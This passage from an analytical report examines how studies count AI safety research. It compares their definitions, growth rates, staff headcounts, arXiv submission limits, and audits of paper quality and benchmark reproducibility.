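| Image-classifier attack | No | Yes | No? | Yes | Yes? |
| Training from human feedback | No? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research agenda | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes? |
| Governance paper | Yes | No? | Yes | Yes | Ethics |
| Forum post on agent foundations | Yes? | No? | Yes | Yes? | Yes? |

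The five definitions disagree on each of the six works. Riedel and Deibel would probably accept the three that ETO would reject and reject the other three. They wanted work motivated by worry about transformative AI, even if it was abstract. ETO wanted work that bears directly on how deployed systems behave, whatever its motive. The two differ this sharply partly because the six works are borderline cases. A paper on making a language model's goals easier to inspect would have a good chance of being accepted under all five definitions.

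Nine of the thirty cells are doubtful. The hardest to settle is whether the governance paper meets ETO's definition. The definition includes "interventions related to AI governance" if they affect how a system performs, but it also describes public policy research as less likely to qualify. A licensing law acts on developers rather than on a system, so the paper probably would not qualify. The forum post is also doubtful because ETO considers papers with abstract contributions less likely to qualify.

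Two studies might not count the attack paper. The Tracker has a safety topic called adversarial robustness, but also a separate class for reliability. Its model found only nine safety papers in 2019, when attacks on image classifiers were already an active research topic, so it must have put most attack papers elsewhere. Roytburg and Miller list robustness as part of safety in the instructions to their language model, but the model receives only papers that match a keyword. Their keywords include "adversarial testing" and "AI robustness" but not "adversarial example". An attack paper might still get through because it contains a common word on the list, such as "testing".

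*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) restricts safety to unintended harm in "non-adversarial environments", so deliberate attacks count as security. Adversarial robustness and red-teaming account for 584 of the Tracker's 2,328 safety papers, so using this definition could remove up to a quarter of its total.

The table also assumes that each study's corpus included the work in question, which is often false. Of the five, only Riedel and Deibel collected posts from the Alignment Forum, but they excluded those posts from their main statistics. Strauss and colleagues use the most inclusive definition in the table but one of the most restricted corpora. The loan audit and the attack paper fit their definition, but each would enter the dataset only if its title or abstract contained a term such as "language model" or "transformer" and at least one of its authors worked at one of the eleven institutions.

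### Growth at a yearly rate

Growth figures also can't be compared directly when they cover different numbers of years. ETO reports that safety research grew by 312% from 2018 to 2023, to 4.12 times its 2018 level. The fifth root of 4.12 is 1.33, so the average growth was about 33% a year. The previous edition's figure of 315% from 2017 to 2022 gives the same rate.

The Tracker's count rose from 9 papers in 2019 to 101 in 2023, or about 83% a year. At that rate the field doubles about every 14 months, compared with every two and a half years at ETO's rate. Growth in AI research as a whole explains little of the difference. The Tracker's conferences grew by about 25% a year over the same period, so safety's share of their papers rose by 46% a year. ETO's figures for 2017 to 2022 imply that safety's share of AI articles rose by about 13% a year.

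A third count supports the slower rate. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* gives 992 papers on responsible AI at leading conferences in 2023, and a later edition gives 329 for 2019.

| Count | Period | Change | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 2017–2022 | 4.15-fold | 33% |
| ETO | 2018–2023 | 4.12-fold | 33% |
| Stanford HAI | 2019–2023 | 329 to 992 | 32% |
| Tracker | 2019–2023 | 9 to 101 | 83% |
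| Tracker | 2020–2023 | 26 to 101 | 57% |
| Tracker | 2019–2024 | 9 to 370 | 110% |

The last three rows show how unstable the Tracker's rate is. Starting one year later lowers it to 57%, and ending one year later raises it to 110%. If the Tracker's model had missed six safety papers in 2019, the true rate for 2019 to 2023 would be about 61% instead of 83%. Six more papers would not visibly change ETO's rate, because ETO's total implies more than 3,000 articles in 2018.

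Even so, both rates could be accurate. Suppose that in 2018 ETO's corpus held 100 articles on the dangers of the most capable models and 3,200 on other safety topics, such as explainability and robustness. If the first group grew by 83% a year and the second by 30%, they would reach about 2,050 and 11,900 articles in five years. The total would have grown by 33% a year, as ETO reports, even though the first group grew as fast as the Tracker's count.

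The numbers in that example are invented, but the Tracker's narrow count has in fact been catching up with Stanford HAI's broader one. Stanford HAI counted 37 times as many papers as the Tracker in 2019, about 10 times as many in 2023, 3.5 times as many in 2024 and twice as many in 2025. Stanford HAI covers more conferences and relies on keywords, so the individual ratios mean little. Their steady fall is more informative, and it is consistent with the field's attention moving to large language models.

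### How broad should a definition be?

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) distinguishes a concept from people's conceptions of it. Nearly everyone accepts that justice matters, for example, but people have rival conceptions of justice because they interpret fairness and desert differently. Safety is likewise a shared concept. Most people want to prevent harm from AI, but they disagree about which harms count as safety issues.

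Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini make the fullest case for a broad conception in *What Is AI Safety?* They ask which definition would be best, rather than how researchers now use the term. They argue that the same research often serves both sides of the supposed divide. Researchers test models for hate speech and for instructions on making chemical weapons in much the same way, and looking inside a model might reveal deception or discrimination. They also argue that if bias research falls outside the field, people will choose between projects by label instead of by how much harm each would prevent, and researchers who study social harms will be missing when governments ask for advice on AI safety.

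This is a good argument about who should belong to a discipline, but a broad definition can still be a poor measure. ETO's total could rise by thousands because explainability became fashionable, even if research on losing control of AI did not grow. The definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend also depends on what a project aims to do. An image-classifier attack written only to beat a rival's score would not qualify, so applying the definition strictly would require judging motives, as Riedel and Deibel did.

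Broad definitions also take a lot of work to apply. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) covers any effort to reduce harm from AI, whether immediate or long-term. Its search terms include "bias", "alignment" and "adversarial", which all have other technical meanings in machine learning, so the researchers had to check the matching papers by hand. That was feasible for a survey of 210 benchmarks but would not be for ETO's corpus.

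Supporters of a narrow definition usually appeal to the scale of the harm. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has argued that other problems stop mattering if humanity goes extinct. Geoffrey Hinton considers bias and discrimination a less serious threat than the possibility that digital intelligence will replace us. Silva and Oduro quote both men and disagree. They argue that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who is judging, and they count anti-Blackness, which people used to justify slavery and colonialism, as one.

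Another argument for a narrow definition doesn't depend on ranking harms. Critics of a field need to be able to isolate it as much as its supporters do. Silva and Oduro themselves used a narrow definition, which allowed them to show that only eight safety papers mention race. That result would have disappeared if they had put fairness and safety in a single class.

Narrow definitions date quickly because they refer to the most capable systems, which change every few years. Research on systems that were once the most capable, such as image classifiers, therefore drops out of the counts for early years.

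A motive test is useful to donors, and it might also filter out papers that do little for safety. The former trader who compiled the Claude-read database concluded that most of its papers were not substantive and that academics had written them mainly to collect citations and advance their careers. But this is one newcomer's impression, and a paper written to advance a career can still be useful. Motives are also hard to check, and some authors may now have a financial reason to mention transformative AI because there is more money for safety research.

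Steinhardt's objection that a motive test can drop a topic once the topic succeeds applies on a large scale to training from human feedback. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post that traces the field's research directions, estimates by a rough measure that arXiv papers on the method rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The post attributes the rise to the method becoming standard practice rather than a safety topic. A motive test would include most of the early papers and few of the later ones, so its count might barely change while the number of papers on the method grew 71-fold. A topic test has the opposite problem, because counting all 1,777 papers as safety research would include much ordinary product development and make one year's work on one method equal to three-quarters of the papers the Tracker found at three conferences in eight years.

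Roytburg and Miller describe two complaints behind many of these disputes. Critics of safety research argue that worrying about unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent from people AI is already harming. Engineers complain that goals such as justice are hard to turn into requirements for a model. Counting papers can't settle either complaint, but both affect what people want counted.

### What a recount needs

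Nobody has to choose a single definition if readers can redraw the boundary themselves. To do that, they need a full list of the accepted and rejected papers, each with a permanent identifier. Riedel and Deibel's public library does this well, with separate tags for rejected and ambiguous items so that a reader with looser standards can add them back. The Tracker's compilers also released their data and code.

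Each paper should have several topic labels instead of one, so that a reader who counts attacks on image classifiers as safety research, but not fairness audits, can compute a total without reclassifying anything. The denominator should be available for every year and source, with a note on whether it includes the safety papers, since that was unclear in Strauss and colleagues' table.

A definition is also easier to apply if it comes with examples of how to classify difficult cases, and ETO's has some of the best. According to ETO, an article arguing that developers should prefer utilitarian ethics to a rival theory probably doesn't count as safety research, but one on methods for making an AI system follow utilitarian values probably does.

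When a language model sorted the papers, the study should report the model's exact version, the full prompt and the date, because companies replace and withdraw models. It should also report error rates on a random sample of the papers it searched.

Researchers could go further and label a shared set of a few hundred borderline papers drawn from existing lists. Silva and Oduro came close to this when they compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's. A shared set would show which topics two studies treat differently, and researchers could then count those topics separately in each corpus. It would not let them convert one study's total into another's, because borderline papers make up a much smaller share of a real corpus than of the shared set.

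## What paper counts say about effort and quality

Even with an agreed definition and known error rates, a paper count measures only the number of papers, while donors and officials mostly want to know how much work went into them and how good that work is. The count can rise because more people work on safety, because each of them writes more, or because researchers elsewhere in AI start publishing on the subject.

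### Counting people

The most detailed headcount dates from September 2025. Its compiler used Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool from Google, to find organisations working on AI safety, then visited their websites and estimated how many full-time staff each one had. The list included 70 technical research organisations and 45 that work on governance, policy or advocacy. The same person made a similar estimate in 2022.

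| | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff | about 300 | about 600 | 2-fold |
| Non-technical safety staff | about 100 | about 500 | 5-fold |
| Safety papers in the AI Safety Research Tracker | 48 | 744 | 15.5-fold |

There was about one conference paper for every six technical staff in 2022, and more than one for each by 2025. A sevenfold rise in productivity over three years is hard to believe, so most of the new papers must come from people outside the headcount. The Tracker's affiliation data support this, since only 16% of its 2026 safety papers have a visible tie to a specialist organisation. ETO's broad count implies about 13,500 safety articles in 2023, or more than 20 for every technical researcher on the 2025 list.

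Commenters on the headcount made a similar point. One, who does technical safety research at a university, said that the figures measure how many people work at AI safety organisations and miss the many academics who work on safety full time without using the label or belonging to one. The commenter suggested looking at Chinese research institutes in particular. The technical list has one Chinese group, at Peking University, whereas Concordia AI counted 28 key groups in China in 2026.

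Other errors make the headcounts too high. Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed with 25 staff, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of transformative AI. The compiler accepted that some of the non-technical figures were probably too high, because they relied on guesses about the fraction of each organisation's staff who worked on safety. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

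The compiler estimated that staff grew 21% a year by fitting a curve to the number of staff in each year from 2010, but the published table gives only one staff figure per organisation. If the curve uses those figures, it includes 40 safety researchers at Anthropic from the year it was founded and misses any growth within organisations. The same figures would put technical staff in 2022 at about 400, a third more than the estimate made at the time. The number of technical staff has therefore grown between one-and-a-half-fold and twofold since 2022, far less than the number of papers.

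A reader thought the curves were flattening in 2025. The compiler answered that the year wasn't over and the list was still missing some organisations founded that year. Hand-compiled lists of papers have the same gap in their final year. Another reader asked for a 2026 edition, but none seems to have appeared.

The headcount and the paper counts are poor substitutes for each other. The headcount includes company staff whose research is never published, while the paper counts include many people who wrote one safety paper before returning to other work. Someone who spends a tenth of the year on safety may produce as many counted papers as someone who works on it full-time.

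### When papers get cheaper to write

Paper counts are evidence of effort only if a paper takes roughly the same amount of work from one year to the next. AI tools have made that assumption much weaker. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), an official arXiv notice, reports 9,869 submissions to the server in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years, then again over the next two. The notice attributes part of the increase to AI tools, which make some parts of research faster and easier.

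The rise was steeper in arXiv's general artificial intelligence section, where Kirchner and colleagues found most of the site's alignment papers. Submissions there grew more than sixfold in the same two years, according to Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's response. If safety papers in the section had tripled, their share of it would have fallen by more than half, and the counts alone would not show whether the field had grown, shrunk or only been slower to take up writing tools.

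AI agents can also do the research itself. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes agents that worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour in models, and the company has released the software for others to run. Anthropic calls the results early signals and did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. But a laboratory that runs such agents can produce more papers without hiring anyone.

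On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month across all subjects, which it calls a stopgap. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, rejected submissions count towards the two, but papers that a co-author submits do not. An older limit of three active submissions at a time still applies.

The author cap did not immediately reduce total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September. One month is too little to judge the cap by. Submissions might have risen faster without it, and authors may still be finding ways around it.

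The cap will affect some authors much more than others, whatever it does to the total. It applies to the person who submits, and the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns. A laboratory with twenty members can still post forty papers a month, while a researcher working alone can post two. Independent safety researchers are therefore more likely to hit the limit than university groups or companies. A company could upload a backlog of old system cards by sharing the job among a few employees.

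The cap also delays some papers. A researcher who finishes six papers in November can post two that month, two in December and two in January, so a third of them count towards the following year. Monthly counts will look smoother, especially around conference deadlines, and some papers will go to forums or personal websites that databases don't cover. Anyone extending a series past September 2026 should mark the break on the chart.

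Another break came in autumn 2025, when, Avasthi recalls, arXiv announced that it would require peer review before accepting position papers and review articles. This affects AI safety more than most subjects, because arguments about AI governance and lists of open problems often take those forms. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, went further and stopped accepting most papers about AI in November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that for about three months it rejected papers that tested or proposed AI models or theorized about AI's future, though it accepted some empirical research on AI in society. Any count that draws on SocArXiv will show a dip that winter, but the dip is not evidence that interest fell.

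Avasthi objects that, under the cap, the number of papers entering the record depends on how much time moderators have instead of how much science people are doing. This is a fair description of the cap's effect on the data, but removing the cap would not restore the old series, because an uncapped count would partly measure how many people had a language model do their writing.

### Two audits

Few people have checked the quality of safety papers systematically. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports a pilot in which its author checked ten alignment papers for five features of careful research. Four were about training from human feedback, three about red-teaming or safety tests, two about interpretability and one about robustness.

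| Feature | Papers with it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Independent verification | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| States remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Ten papers is a very small sample, but finding none is still somewhat informative. If 28% of alignment papers had such verification, all ten papers in a random sample would lack it only about 4% of the time.

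The meaning of the zero is less clear. The test counts only verification in the paper itself, and other people usually replicate a result after it has come out, so a new paper has little chance of passing however often its work is replicated later. The pilot also has no comparison group from the rest of machine learning, so it can't show that alignment research is worse in this respect. One person did all the marking, whereas the registered plan calls for two people and at least 30 papers. That larger study is in progress. The 90% for stating remaining risks is also somewhat suspect, because any substantial section on limitations was enough to pass. In a separate audit of eight papers, structured or quantified statements of remaining risk were almost entirely missing.

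In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to run the code for all 31 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) they could find on jailbreaks, hallucination and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. All had appeared between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and November 2024. Two doctoral researchers independently followed each benchmark's instructions, gave up on any that still failed after four hours, and recorded the better of the two outcomes. The work took more than 220 hours.

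Only 39% of the benchmarks had code that ran without changes, and 6% came with any discussion of ethics, although some included successful jailbreak responses that anyone could copy. These percentages appear to be out of all 31 benchmarks, four of which had no public code. If so, 12 of the 27 with code, or 44%, ran without changes. Chu and colleagues found code for 87% of the benchmarks, but for only 44% of 382 papers on the same subjects that did not introduce a benchmark.

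Code that doesn't run also affects later papers that build on it. Some of the benchmarks didn't specify which version of OpenAI's software library they used, and a later version broke them. Each team that uses one of these benchmarks makes its own repairs, so two papers that report scores on the same benchmark may have run slightly different tests. A paper count includes all of these papers, even though their combined results may show little.

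Chu and colleagues also give one of the largest totals for safety research, nearly 50,000 of the 250,000 papers on language models in the two years after ChatGPT's release. There is reason to doubt this total, because when they searched the same database, Semantic Scholar, for ordinary papers on hallucination, most of the roughly 37,100 results only mentioned the problem as background.

### Weighting papers by quality

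If some papers are worth much more than others, a count can give them more weight. The usual weights are citations, but these measure attention. Chu and colleagues found that benchmarks received more citations when their authors were prominent or their code ran immediately. Code quality, as scored by automatic tools, made no detectable difference to citations. Runnable code makes a benchmark better, so citations partly reflect quality, but they also reflect fame.

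Language models could in principle read and grade every paper. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to test this kind of judgement, asked models to predict from summaries which of two papers would collect citations faster, and they did badly. Its creators suspect that citations are a flawed measure of quality, so a poor score may be weak evidence about the models' judgement. A reader of the LessWrong version, *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, asked whether a human researcher could do well on the test.

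*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used expert opinion instead. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for safety research, based on questions behind 93 real proposals from Anthropic's fellowship programme and some questions of their own. Four safety researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and were given with strong confidence. They estimate that other researchers would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time.

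The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing, and almost all the other models scored within the range of chance. Fable 5 agreed on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those are among the 92, it was right on only about four of the remaining 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues suspect that models pay too much attention to how well a proposal answers the question it was given. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they are among the best models on general tests of carrying out tasks on their own.

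Some readers of *TASTE* on LessWrong thought the comparison was unfair to the models because the researchers could talk to each other before settling on a score and the models could not. One of the benchmark's creators conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another reader estimated that the humans had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 had used very little computation and no web search, so neither had given a considered opinion.

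The human results matter more for weighting papers by quality. Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion and the filter for strong confidence raised this to 68%, and it reached 77% only after Baig and colleagues dropped the pairs with similar scores. Experts therefore agree about which proposals are clearly good or bad, but not much about the rest. Finished papers may be easier to judge because they have results, but nobody seems to have run the same test on them.

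Unreliable quality judgments particularly distort growth figures. Suppose a field publishes 100 good papers every year while its weak papers increase from 100 to 900, and a model classifies 60% of each kind correctly. In the first year, it labels 60 good papers and 40 weak ones as good, for a total of 100. In the last year, it labels 60 good papers and 360 weak ones as good, for a total of 420. The quality-adjusted count has more than quadrupled, although the number of good papers hasn't changed. With 77% accuracy, the count would still rise from 100 to 284.

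Models do much better when the outcome is measurable. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave them eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model chose the experiments, a separate program ran them and reported the results, and the model decided what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computing time, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The confidence interval is wide, and picking good experiments on a fixed problem is a different skill from recognising which problems matter. But the result suggests that models would be more useful for checking papers than for ranking them.

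Whether a paper's code runs is a good thing to check, because the answer doesn't depend on taste. Chu and colleagues' two researchers took about eight hours per repository. At that pace, one person would need up to three years to test the code of all 744 safety papers that the Tracker found for 2025. AI agents could probably do most of the testing in days, and paper counts could then include the number with working code alongside the total.
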